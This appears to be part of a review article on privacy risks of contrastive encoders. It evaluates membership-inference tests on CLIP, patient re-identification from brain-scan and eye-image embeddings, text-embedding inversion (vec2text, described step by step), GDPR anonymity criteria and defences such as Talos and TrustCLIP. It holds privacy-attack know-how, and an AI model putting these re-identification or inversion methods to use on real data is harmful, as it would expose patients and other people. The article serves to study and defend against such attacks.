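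A check by Ko and colleagues raises a further doubt about the weakly supervised attack. They replaced the high-similarity pairs with random picks from the pool, about 62% of which were LAION pairs. On the largest LAION model, the attack still found 70.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 72.0% for the standard version. A classifier that had only learned to recognize LAION's pictures and captions would behave the same way. Running the attack on embeddings from a model not trained on LAION would show how much of its success comes from recognizing the collection.

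### Matching names to faces

Another kind of audit tests whether a model trained on any pictures of a particular person, rather than on one specific picture. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) gave a model up to 30 photographs of someone and had it choose the best-matching name for each from 1,000 candidates. They repeated this with 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model chose the correct name more often than any other for at least one phrasing, they concluded that it had trained on pictures of that person captioned with the name.

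Since a face says little about its owner's name, a model that picks the right one has probably learned it from the data.

On OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the test identified more than 69% of members on average, with no false positives. The members were celebrities who each appeared fewer than 300 times in the 400 million image-text pairs. On the largest model, the test identified about three in five of those who appeared 25 to 50 times.

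The absence of false positives means very little, because the study had only eight non-members. All 507 celebrities first considered were in LAION, as were ten of the 18 less internationally known European actors considered next. Zero errors among eight people is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 31%.

The controlled experiment by Hintersdorf and colleagues is much stronger. They trained 18 models on Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of 2.8 million image-text pairs whose creators had replaced names with general words such as "actor". They added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities and left out those of another 100. With 75 pictures per person, the test found more than 95% of members and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of non-members. With 10 pictures it found about two thirds of members, and with one it found 24.9%, for the one architecture whose results they give in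 detail. Accuracy on new data was still improving when training ended, so the models had learned the names without overfitting in the usual sense.

This experiment avoids the main problem in the other audits, because members and non-members were the same kind of people and it was certain who was in the training data. It is the best evidence here that an image-text model can reveal whether a person was in its training data. The test photographs came from a separate collection of celebrity pictures, so an attacker probably doesn't need the training pictures, although two collections gathered from the web may overlap.

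The measured false-positive rate of up to 1.8% is a safer guide than Hintersdorf and colleagues' argument that false positives are almost impossible by chance. They take the probability that a random guess picks the right name, 1 in 1,000, and multiply it across the photographs. This assumes that mistakes on different photographs are independent, but a model that wrongly links a face to a name may do so on every photograph. It might also guess from a person's apparent sex and origin, which makes some names much more likely than others. A negative result is weak evidence that a person's pictures were not in the training data, since the model may have trained on them without a name attached.

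### Testing with names alone

This method requires auditors to collect people's photographs and send them to the model, which is itself a privacy problem. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called UMID that needs only text, such as a name, and the model's weights. The test starts with an input of random noise, repeatedly adjusts it to bring its embedding closer to the name's, and runs this process many times. Cheng and colleagues expect a name from the training set to produce closer matches and more consistent results than an unfamiliar one. They compare each name's results with those of 100 gibberish strings and flag the name if its results look different.

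The CLIP models were trained on the same kind of data that Hintersdorf and colleagues used, with 100 members and 100 non-members. The table gives accuracy with one picture per person and with 75 pictures per person. The competing methods had access to photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50, 1 / 75 pictures | ViT-B/32, 1 / 75 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| UMID, text only | 91.7% / 90.3% | 68.4% / 69.5% |
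| Shadow models | 70.4% / 72.2% | 66.9% / 67.3% |
| Name-to-face test | 68.4% / 69.1% | 67.7% / 69.3% |
| Ko and colleagues' weakly supervised attack | 66.8% / 67.1% | 68.1% / 69.0% |

UMID had a large advantage on ResNet-50 but almost none on the vision transformer. On models that match voices with text, its accuracy was 91% to 93% for LibriSpeech and about 82% for a more varied collection of recordings.

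The baselines look too weak. The name-to-face test found only about 40% of members with 75 training pictures each, compared with over 95% in the original study. Cheng and colleagues gave it three photographs instead of 30, which probably explains part of the difference. Its reported figures are also inconsistent. For ResNet-50 with one picture, its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 61% on a balanced set of members and non-members, but the reported accuracy is 68.4%. UMID's figures for that model are roughly consistent with each other, but they imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. In a separate test where only 10% of the people were members, Cheng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.2% while finding 90% of members.

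UMID also did about equally well whether a person had one training picture or 75. Cheng and colleagues infer that even minimal exposure is detectable. But the name-to-face test was far more successful with more pictures, as expected if the model was learning to link a face with a name. UMID may instead detect that the name appeared in the training text, whatever picture came with it. Training a model with some names attached to unrelated pictures would distinguish between these explanations.

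It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to a released model. The small models were trained on few names, so they may have processed an absent person's name much like gibberish. A training set of 400 million captions contains most common first names and surnames many times, so the name of someone who is not in it could look very different from gibberish to the model and trigger a false positive. Made-up combinations of common names would be a better comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried invented names such as "Karinix", which lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but a web-trained model would not recognize these names either. They did not test released models, calling such audits "methodologically unreliable" because nobody can be sure who is in the training data.

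### Test pictures that leaked into training

Researchers who test models on public pictures sometimes find that the models have already trained on them. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION for pictures from standard test collections. They counted a picture as identical to a LAION picture if the similarity between their CLIP embeddings was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

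They then tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION, using samples of 200 pictures from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The model had to find each picture's caption among 31,783 captions. It ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of the pictures with an identical copy in LAION and for 36.0% of those without one. For nearly identical copies, the figures were 34.9% and 33.1%, a difference well within the variation between samples.

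The gap for identical pictures is unlikely to be due to chance. The model got 33.2% right on Flickr30k as a whole, and almost none of that collection is in LAION, so the true gap may be closer to 12 points than 10. Results for leaked pictures varied less between samples. The sampling explains this better than the model's familiarity with those pictures, which Ramos and colleagues suggest as the reason. Their leakage rates imply that only about 230 Flickr30k pictures had identical copies, so each sample of 200 contained most of them.

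But easier pictures could explain the gap. People tend to repost clear and striking photographs, and LAION kept only pairs that CLIP scored as well matched. Both processes favour pictures that are easy for a CLIP-like model to describe. The study's comparison with randomly chosen pictures controls for sample size but not for how difficult the pictures are.

The ImageNet results give some support to this explanation. The model correctly classified 60.2% of the pictures with exact copies and 67.7% of those with near copies, which is 6 and 13.5 points above its accuracy on the full set. If memorization were the main cause, accuracy should rise at least as much for exact copies as for near copies. However, only 271 ImageNet pictures had exact copies, so the 60.2% figure is imprecise.

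Running the same test on a model trained without these pictures could settle the question. If that model also scored 10 to 12 points higher on the leaked part of Flickr30k than on the rest, the leaked pictures are easier. The cleanest version would be to train on LAION with the copies removed, but that would also be the most expensive.

### Recovering training pictures

Extracting a recognizable training picture from CLIP would be much stronger evidence than any membership score. *LeakyCLIP: Extracting Training Data from CLIP* (2025) aims to do this, and *TrustCLIP* (2026) cites it in a proposal for private visual features. To support a claim of extraction, the recovered picture has to resemble the training picture more closely than one recovered from a model trained without that picture. A realistic picture of the right subject is not enough, because CLIP has learned what thousands of things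 look like, and a separate image generator can add convincing detail that was never in CLIP.

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) illustrates why the quality of inverted images is a poor test of memorization. The images generated from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, looked better than those from models trained on 12 or 15 million. The paper attributes this to larger training sets making inversion more successful. But Jayaraman and colleagues found that models memorize individual pairs less as the training set grows, so better images may reflect better general knowledge rather than memorization.

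The attacker must also be able to find the right result without already having the picture. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) concerns new models built on existing encoders, so the pictures at risk are those used to train the new model. In its experiments with CLIP, the method used each real training picture to find the closest candidate embedding, then rescaled the candidate using the real embedding's length before turning it into an image. The paper suggests that general statistics about the training set might replace the real pictures. Until someone shows that this works, the results are stronger evidence of what information a model contains than of what an outsider could extract.

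### What a claim of misuse would need

Several of these studies propose that people could use such tests to find out whether a company took their data. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that European law already lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them, although searching a huge unstructured dataset for one person is difficult. A person deciding whether to ask the company needs only a reasonable suspicion, but a public accusation or a lawsuit needs much better evidence.

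The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the person was in the data. The table shows this chance for starting estimates of 50% and 1%.

| Test | Members found | Non-members flagged | Correct if the prior chance is 50% | Correct if the prior chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-to-face, small models, 75 pictures | 95% | 1.8% | 98% | 35% |
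| UMID, ResNet-50, 1 picture | 98% | 16% | 86% | 6% |
| A hypothetical stricter test | 95% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The name-to-face test might be convincing for a celebrity, who is probably in any large web collection. If a private person has a 1% chance of being in it, the test's false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for a positive result to be 99% likely to be correct. The controlled study had 100 non-members, but measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands.

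Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even very large tests on other people's records measure the wrong error rate. A court would need to know how often the attack would flag the disputed picture if the company had trained the model without it. Suppose that, because of chance variation in training, the attack would flag that picture half the time when it was left out, but would never flag any other non-member. Tests on the other pictures would show a false-positive rate of zero, but the rate for the disputed picture would be 50%. Measuring that rate would require retraining the company's model many times without the picture, which an outsider can't do.

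Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, report that attacks often flag records that closely resemble a training record but were not in the training set. A company accused of using someone's holiday photograph could reply that it had trained on a different photograph of the same beach, and could show a judge that the attack makes this kind of mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also accept other kinds of proof, such as recovering a long and specific part of a record from the model, which would hardly ever happen by accident. Owners can also mark their data before they publish it, for example by adding a randomly chosen nine-digit number to each news article. They can then accuse a model of training on the data if it ranks the real number first among a million randomly chosen alternatives. The probability of a false accusation is at most one in a million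 for any model, because a model that never trained on the real number is no more likely to rank it first than any of the alternatives.

The same idea could repair the name-to-face test. Someone could publish photographs under a pseudonym drawn at random from a list of 10,000, then check whether a later model matched their face to that pseudonym ahead of all the others. If they chose a single phrasing in advance, the false-positive rate would be at most one in 10,000. The method can't help with photographs already online, and it would miss many people who had published only a few. Even on a model trained on 2.8 million pairs, the name-to-face test found only about a quarter of the people who appeared once.

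## What stored embeddings reveal about the people they describe

Sharing embeddings instead of raw records protects people only if the embeddings retain little information about those records. This is true whether or not the encoder was trained on the records. Researchers have tested how much embeddings retain by matching embeddings from the same person, predicting personal attributes from them, and reconstructing the original image or text.

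### Matching brain scans

The shape of a brain is distinctive enough to identify a person. Bajar and colleagues cite a 2014 system, BrainPrint, that recognized people by it with near-perfect accuracy, and 2018 research in which the relevant features stayed distinctive for years. They had earlier found that 66% to 73% of subjects could still be identified after the face was removed from their brain scans, a common precaution. In 2026 they tested whether encoders preserve this information even when they aren't trained to recognize people.

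The scans came from two collections, OASIS-2 and MIRIAD. OASIS-2 covers 150 people with 2 to 5 scanning sessions each. MIRIAD covers 69 people with 4 to 12 scans each, for a total of 708 scans. Both include people with and without Alzheimer's disease.

Each scan takes a turn as the one whose embedding a hospital has released. The attacker runs every other scan in the collection through the same encoder and picks the one with the most similar embedding. The match is correct if both scans show the same person. For embeddings a and b, the similarity is

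1 / (1 + Σ_k |a_k − b_k| / (|a_k| + |b_k|))

where k runs over the coordinates. Because of the division, a difference between 0.1 and 0.2 counts as much as one between 10 and 20, so faint features weigh as much as strong ones.

The table shows the share of scans matched correctly. In the last row, 15 anatomical measurements replace the encoder. Random guessing would correctly match about 0.7% of scans on OASIS-2 and 1.4% on MIRIAD.

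| Encoder | Training method | OASIS-2 | MIRIAD | MIRIAD, 2–5 scans per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Contrastive, guided by anatomy and age | 92.1% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Contrastive (SimCLR) | 66.5% | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Contrastive (MoCo-v3) | 57.6% | 98.2% | 93.4% |
| DINO-ViT | DINO, on everyday photographs | 82.4% | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| SAM-Med3D | Supervised, outlining organs | 13.9% | 89.6% | 62.5% |
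| 15 measurements | None | 75.0% | 99.9% | not tested |

All five encoders did far better than guessing, including DINO-ViT, which was not trained on medical images. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers had also revealed race, even when all their training faces came from one race.

The full MIRIAD test favours the attacker, though. It includes up to 12 scans per person from at most nine visits, so some people have several scans from the same visit. Matching a scan to another from the same visit counts as a success. Having about ten scans per person also gives the attacker many chances to find a close match. The last column repeats the test with a random two to five scans per person. If someone has 12 scans that include three same-visit pairs, only about one in eight of the remaining scans would still have its partner. The four self-supervised encoders still matched more than 91% of scans,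 so same-visit pairs can't explain most of their success. They may explain more of SAM-Med3D's, which fell by 27 percentage points.

OASIS-2 is a harder test because its sessions were at least a year apart. Its providers had also removed the skull from each scan and aligned the brains to a common template, which may have erased some identifying detail.

Neither collection is large enough to show how well the attack would work on a big hospital's records. If each wrong person had the same small chance of scoring higher than the right one, a success rate of 92% among 150 people would fall to 57% among 1,000 and to less than 1% among 10,000. The real decline would probably be slower, because some brains are much more distinctive than others.

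### How certain is a match?

Every scan in these tests had a correct match. A real attacker often doesn't know whether a patient is in their collection, and a search for the nearest embedding returns someone even if the patient is absent. A high similarity score is therefore useful to the attacker only if it is good evidence that two scans come from the same person.

Bajar and colleagues measure this with a linkability score that runs from 0 to 1:

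∫ p(t | same person) · max(0, P(same person | t) − P(different people | t)) dt

Here t is the similarity of two embeddings. For pairs from the same person, the formula averages how much more likely it is, given t, that the embeddings come from one person than from two. A pair counts as zero if its t makes two people more likely.

A linkability score depends on how common true matches are assumed to be. Suppose a certain similarity occurs nine times as often between scans of the same person as between scans of different people. If half of all pairs are true matches, a pair with that similarity has a 90% chance of being one and contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the score. If only one pair in 100 is a true match, the chance falls to about 8% and the pair contributes nothing. A high score under one assumption therefore doesn't guarantee reliable matches in a large search.

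AnatCL had the highest linkability of the five encoders, at 0.93 on OASIS-2 and 0.97 on MIRIAD, and SAM-Med3D had the lowest, at 0.26 and 0.51. The SimCLR encoder scored 0.66 and 0.79, and the MoCo-v3 encoder scored 0.56 and 0.85. A hospital with repeat scans can use the score to compare encoders before it releases anything.

### Predicting sex

For each encoder, Bajar and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a patient's recorded sex from the embedding, and tested it on patients whose scans were not used to train it. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The last two columns show results for classifiers trained on one collection and tested on the other.

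| Encoder | Within OASIS-2 | Within MIRIAD | OASIS-2 to MIRIAD | MIRIAD to OASIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 67.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% | 51.3% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 70.1% | 77.9% | 50.0% | 61.7% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 90.9% | 95.5% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 78.9% | 87.2% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| SAM-Med3D | 86.3% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 78.6% |

Within a collection, the MoCo-v3 encoder (Brain-MRI-SSL) revealed sex most clearly. MIRIAD has only 69 people, so if the classifier gets either all or none of a person's scans wrong, the gap between 95.5% and 77.9% amounts to roughly 12 people, which is still too large a difference to plausibly be chance.

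Most of the classifiers did little better than guessing when trained on one collection and tested on another. An attacker with labelled scans from another clinic would therefore have learned much less than the within-collection figures suggest, except from SAM-Med3D's embeddings. But the other embeddings may still contain the information. For the SimCLR encoder, the classifier trained on OASIS-2 had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% and a precision of 27.6% on MIRIAD. A classifier that called every scan female would get those scores, since about 55% of MIRIAD's subjects are women and averaging the precision over both sexes halves that share. This probably happened because scans from the two collections occupy different regions of the embedding space, perhaps because they were preprocessed differently. An attacker who corrected for the shift might recover much of the lost accuracy.

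The same problem could affect matching. The attack that motivates the study involves a patient scanned at two clinics, but in the tests both scans always came from the same collection. The results therefore don't show how far the matching rates would fall if the scans came from different clinics.

### Why the training objective doesn't settle the risk

Knowing that an encoder is contrastive does not help much in predicting how much its embeddings reveal. Of two contrastive encoders tested on OASIS-2, MoCo-v3 revealed sex better than SimCLR by about 20 percentage points, but SimCLR had the higher matching rate, at 66.5% against 57.6%. The matching ranking also depends on the attacker's choice of similarity measure. With cosine similarity, SimCLR's rate fell to 47.9% and MoCo-v3's rose to 64.6%.

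SAM-Med3D's embeddings were the hardest to match but the second most revealing of sex. A hospital that chose the encoder because its embeddings are hard to match would still release data that reveals patients' sex.

The encoders differ in several ways besides their training objective. 3D-Neuro-SimCLR processes a whole scan with an 18-layer network and outputs 512 numbers, while Brain-MRI-SSL processes 20 slices with a 50-layer network and averages the results into 2,048 numbers. AnatCL works on maps of grey matter, which emphasize individual anatomy. Three anatomical descriptors guided its training, and Bajar and colleagues could identify people almost as well from those descriptors alone as from its full embeddings. SAM-Med3D's low matching rates may likewise come as much from its training data or preprocessing as from its use of labels.

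A contrastive loss trains an encoder to recognize altered copies of one scan, not a new scan of the same patient taken a year later. SimCLR even pushes two scans of one patient apart if they land in the same training batch. In these results, embeddings of a patient's scans taken a year apart still matched, presumably because the anatomy that helps an encoder recognize altered copies is still there a year later.

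### The dispute over eye and chest images

Before the brain-scan study, Nebbia and colleagues (2025) reported in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* that embeddings could be used to retrieve other images of the same patient. According to Bajar and colleagues, Nebbia's team tested frozen medical encoders on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image the eye in cross-section. The embeddings also exposed demographic attributes. Engelmann and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal with *Near-identical images, not foundation models, explain purported re-identification*.

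If a clinic photographs an eye twice within a minute, almost any method can match the two pictures, including a direct comparison of pixels. A matching rate measured on a test that includes such pairs can't show whether the encoder would recognize the patient at the next appointment.

If simple image similarity is enough to match two pictures of a patient, an embedding that preserves this similarity still links the patient's records, even though the foundation model isn't what makes the patient identifiable. In the brain-scan study, 15 anatomical measurements matched OASIS-2 scans better than three of the five encoders did, but that doesn't make the patients any safer. The practical risk depends on whether an attacker needs a near-identical image, because that image would have to come from the same appointment, and few outsiders would have one.

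Later evidence suggests that such an image isn't always necessary, since the OASIS-2 matches came from scans taken at least a year apart. However, a brain may be easier to recognize than an eye or a chest.

In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on features that frozen encoders had extracted from OCT scans of the eye. They report that such encoders make it possible to re-identify patients. They studied matching within one device and across devices. This distinction is useful because scans from similar equipment can look alike even when the patients are different.

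Models trained specifically to recognize patients can also match eyes. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) describes a model that used a retinal photograph to find the right person among thousands, and that worked across devices. Removing near-duplicate pictures made no discernible difference, which seems to count against Engelmann and colleagues' argument. However, a second picture of the same region in that collection usually meant the first was poor quality, so the near-duplicates may not have been easy matches.

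Chest X-rays are also distinctive. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two X-rays showed the same person, and it was right 95.55% of the time. If the error rate is the same for matching and non-matching pairs, comparing one X-ray with one from every other patient in their collection of 30,805 would produce about 1,370 false matches, so the network would narrow the search but not identify the patient on its own.

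The retinal and chest models show that the images contain enough information to identify patients, but they don't show that a general-purpose encoder keeps that information. Engelmann and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason not to treat Nebbia and colleagues' rates as the risk from images taken on different occasions or devices, but it doesn't establish that the risk disappears once the near-identical images are removed.

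In a March 2026 commentary, Rui Santos and colleagues accept that medical encoders may retain biometric and demographic information, but express "cautious optimism" that better model design and rules on use can protect patients (reported in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*).

### Rebuilding images

An attacker who can rebuild the input from its embedding doesn't need another record of the person. Contrastive encoders provide no way to turn an embedding back into a picture, so Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a separate image generator to do it. The generator, RCDM, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. During training, each picture's embedding guides it.

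The generator can produce many pictures from one embedding, and only the details that the embedding fixes stay the same in all of them. Pictures generated from self-supervised embeddings consistently kept the object's size, the background's colours, and whether the original was in colour or grey. They also kept more of the background and the object's style than pictures generated from supervised embeddings. When Bordes and colleagues used the output of the projection head instead, the pictures mostly kept just the general subject. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' rotation test, in which the embedding retained information that the head discarded.

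To check the results, Bordes and colleagues embedded the generated pictures. For a DINO encoder, the original was almost always the generated picture's nearest neighbour, with an average rank of 1.00. However, a generated picture that closely matches the embedding can still differ from the photograph. If the embedding encodes the presence of a face but not its exact features, the generator can add a convincing face that belongs to nobody. An investigator who treated the result as a portrait could accuse the wrong person. Matching, by contrast, compares the embedding with pictures of real people.

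### Recovering text

Text is easier to check, because a recovered sentence either matches the original or doesn't. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built an attack called vec2text. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can query the encoder. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess at the text.
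2. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
3. A second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess stops improving or reaches a set number of corrections.

Repeatedly correcting the guessed text makes recovery much more accurate. For passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) embedded with an open model called GTR-base, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, the attack recovered 40.6% of passages exactly, and this rose to 92.0% when it kept several candidate texts at each round. Longer texts were harder to recover. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the full attack recovered 60.9% of texts averaging 32 tokens but only 8.0% of those averaging 81.

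Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of 32-token extracts from clinical notes in which fake names had replaced the patients' real ones. The attack recovered 89.2% of full names, up from 10.8% in its first guess, and reproduced 26.0% of the extracts exactly. Some errors were close, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson". The medical details could hardly have revealed names that were inserted afterwards, so the attack must have recovered them from the embeddings.

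*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and obtained similar results. After one correction, its reconstructions on GTR-base scored 49.4 for overlap with the original wording, compared with 50.7 in the earlier study. On OpenAI's model, they scored 40.8, compared with 44.1.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the attack to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when judging whether a recovery was exact.

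| Text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records. Many may follow common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to recover. The 47.4% figure is therefore not an estimate for clinical notes.

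Elaasar and Lopes point out that they didn't test how well the attack works without the real embedding. That matters little for the exact matches, since a language model would very rarely guess a whole 60-character request by chance. It matters more for their finding that even inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Unrelated English sentences can also score highly on this measure, so the study doesn't show how much of the similarity came from the embeddings.

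A determined attacker could probably recover more than these rates suggest. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate text at each step. In the 2023 experiment on GTR-base, the wider search had more than doubled exact recovery. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train their attack on OpenAI's model, an amount of computing that a company or a university group could easily afford.

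The study is evidence that text embeddings can be inverted, but it doesn't show that a contrastive loss makes them so, because it has no comparison with encoders trained in another way. Contrastive training is common for text encoders, so text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed may well have used it. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) describes its use in an earlier family of OpenAI text encoders, which doesn't establish how OpenAI or Mistral trained these two models.

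### When would an embedding be anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so hospitals have a strong reason to hope that embeddings count as anonymous. Data are personal if they relate to someone who is identified or could be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains how to apply this test in its draft guidelines. Even the final version would be the board's interpretation of the GDPR, which the courts could overrule.

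Embeddings count as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. Whether they meet this test can differ between organizations. A research institute with no other scans of the patients may be unable to identify anyone from a set of embeddings that another hospital could match easily. But if the institute is likely to pass the embeddings to that hospital, they become personal data for the institute too. A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive.

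**No record isolation** requires that no combination of values be unique to one person. Each brain-scan embedding contains between 384 and 2,048 decimal numbers, so almost every scan will have a unique vector and fail this criterion. Failing doesn't by itself make the data personal, but the hospital must then examine whether someone could use the unique record, perhaps with other data, to single out the patient.

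**No linkage** means that nobody can match a record to the same person's record in another dataset. The matching tests address this criterion most directly. The draft's example of data that could pass is measurements of a bodily state that varies over time and is similar in many patients. Brain anatomy is nearly the opposite, because it is stable and distinctive. The tests correctly matched 92% of scans taken at least a year apart, which is strong evidence that AnatCL embeddings fail this criterion, at least where the recipient has other scans of the same patients. The evidence is incomplete because the tests didn't match scans between datasets.

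A low average matching rate wouldn't be enough to pass. According to the EDPB, a technique can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, as long as the attacker can tell which result to trust. If an attacker couldn't tell SAM-Med3D's correct matches on OASIS-2 (14%) from the wrong ones (86%), the matches would identify nobody, but if those with the highest similarity were nearly always right, those patients would be identifiable. A hospital therefore needs to know how many matches an attacker could make with very few errors, which the overall rate doesn't show.

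The **no inference** criterion rules out conclusions about an identifiable person that depend on the released data and could affect that person's rights or interests. Predicting sex from an embedding depends on the released data, as did He and Zhang's prediction of race from face embeddings. But a prediction from an unnamed embedding concerns an identifiable person only if someone can connect the embedding to that person. An attacker who does so by matching it to a named scan probably already knows the patient's sex.

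Inferring that the patient is in the dataset at all may be more damaging. The EDPB gives the example of data that could let someone deduce that Alex belongs to a rowing club. In MIRIAD, 46 of the 69 people had Alzheimer's disease, so linking a named scan to a similar release would suggest a diagnosis. The study of heart recordings raised the same concern about membership in a training set, but linking a scan to a release is possible even if the encoder never trained on the patient.

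Text embeddings can count as personal data before anyone applies the three criteria. The draft treats data as clearly personal if they contain codes that someone can easily reverse to obtain an identifier. Embeddings of short clinical notes fit that description for anyone who can query the encoder and run vec2text, which recovered 89% of full names. But the text of a request such as "What are the symptoms of asthma?" identifies nobody, so even perfect recovery would expose a person only if the database also links the embedding to an account or to other requests by the same user.

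Whether embeddings count as anonymous can change as attacks improve. Under the draft, anonymous data become personal again if the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, and the EDPB recommends checking this periodically. A clinic that had classified its embedded notes as anonymous in 2022 would have had to reconsider when vec2text appeared the following year.

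## Defenses and their measured costs

Developers who want to reduce these leaks must first decide whom to protect. Changing what an embedding contains helps people whose records are encoded later, while changing how the encoder is trained helps people in its training set. The two aims can conflict. One defense that hid attributes well also made it easier to detect whether a record was in the training set.

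### Hiding a chosen attribute

He and Zhang designed Talos to keep one sensitive attribute, such as race, out of the embedding. During training, a small classifier called the adversary tries to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The encoder's loss becomes

L_Talos = L_contrastive − λ · L_adversary

where L_adversary is high when the adversary predicts badly. The encoder lowers its loss by matching views and by making the adversary fail, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. Training alternates between the two sides. In one pass through the data only the adversary learns, and in the next the encoder and projection head learn. The adversary reads the encoder's output because developers discard the head, so hiding race only in the head's output would protect nobody.

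Talos reduced the accuracy of race inference from 70.1% to 60.2% on the face dataset UTKFace with ResNet-18. Guessing achieves 42.1%, so the defense removed only about a third of the attacker's advantage. The model kept its accuracy on its intended task, gender classification. The attacker trained a new network on Talos embeddings, which is a fairer test than reusing an attack built for unprotected embeddings.

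The loss may explain why so much information survived. With two equally common groups, an adversary that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 50%, and its loss is 0.69. If the encoder misleads the adversary into giving the right group only 1%, the adversary's loss rises to 4.6, which the encoder's loss rewards more than leaving the adversary at 50%. But an attacker who trains a new classifier on those embeddings can learn to reverse the adversary's answers and be right almost every time. Alternating the training lets the adversary adapt, but the encoder can still fool it without removing the information.

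Talos also needs every training picture to be labeled with the sensitive attribute. Someone therefore has to collect the information that the defense is meant to hide, which undermines the argument that contrastive learning needs no annotators. Talos hides only the attribute the developer chose. Hiding race reduced accuracy only slightly here, but race and gender are almost unrelated in UTKFace. Accuracy would probably fall more if the hidden attribute helped with the intended task.

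He and Zhang compared Talos with Olympus, an existing defense for supervised models. Olympus inserts a network that rewrites each embedding, then uses labels to fine-tune the whole model against an adversary. It reduced attribute inference more than Talos. However, on Places100 with ResNet-50, a membership attack on the class predictions was right 63.1% of the time against Olympus and 51.3% against Talos. He and Zhang attribute the difference to the fine-tuning, which lets the whole network fit the unaltered training pictures, whereas Talos trains only the final layer on them. Olympus also lowered accuracy on the intended task in several tests.

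A third defense, AttriGuard, replaces each embedding with an altered one chosen to mislead an attribute classifier. It had almost no effect in a test on Places100 with ResNet-18. Attackers identified the type of scene 17.6% of the time with AttriGuard and 17.8% with MemGuard, which alters only class predictions and so leaves the embeddings unprotected. With Talos, they succeeded 13.2% of the time.

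He and Zhang give membership privacy, attribute privacy and accuracy equal weight, so they recommend Talos over Olympus. But a hospital that embeds patients' scans with an encoder trained on public photographs has little reason to worry about membership privacy, so it might prefer Olympus if it can accept the loss of accuracy.

SPAct (2022) applies adversarial training to video, using the contrastive objective to remove private details, such as a person's identity, while keeping the information needed to recognize actions. According to *TrustCLIP*, SPAct protects data for a single task and against attackers that classify people, but not against attackers that generate pictures.

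### Making pictures harder to rebuild

TrustCLIP defends against reconstruction by adding a small network to an unchanged CLIP image encoder. This network alters the encoder's output before that output is stored or sent. The training objective resembles that of Talos, but the adversary is an image generator used to reconstruct the original image. The added network and a task model, such as a classifier, are trained together to perform the task well and increase the generator's error. The added network has about one million weights and increases running time by less than 2%.

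On SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the defense lowered classification accuracy only from 83.4% to 82.8%. It raised the perceived difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, as measured by the program DreamSim, from 0.21 to 0.80. Random noise that changed the features by the same amount gave a smaller difference, 0.64, and cut accuracy to 12.5%.

An attacker who knew about the defense and retrained the generator on protected features did only slightly better. The attacker's squared pixel error was about 1.8 times what it was on unprotected features, compared with 2.0 times without retraining.

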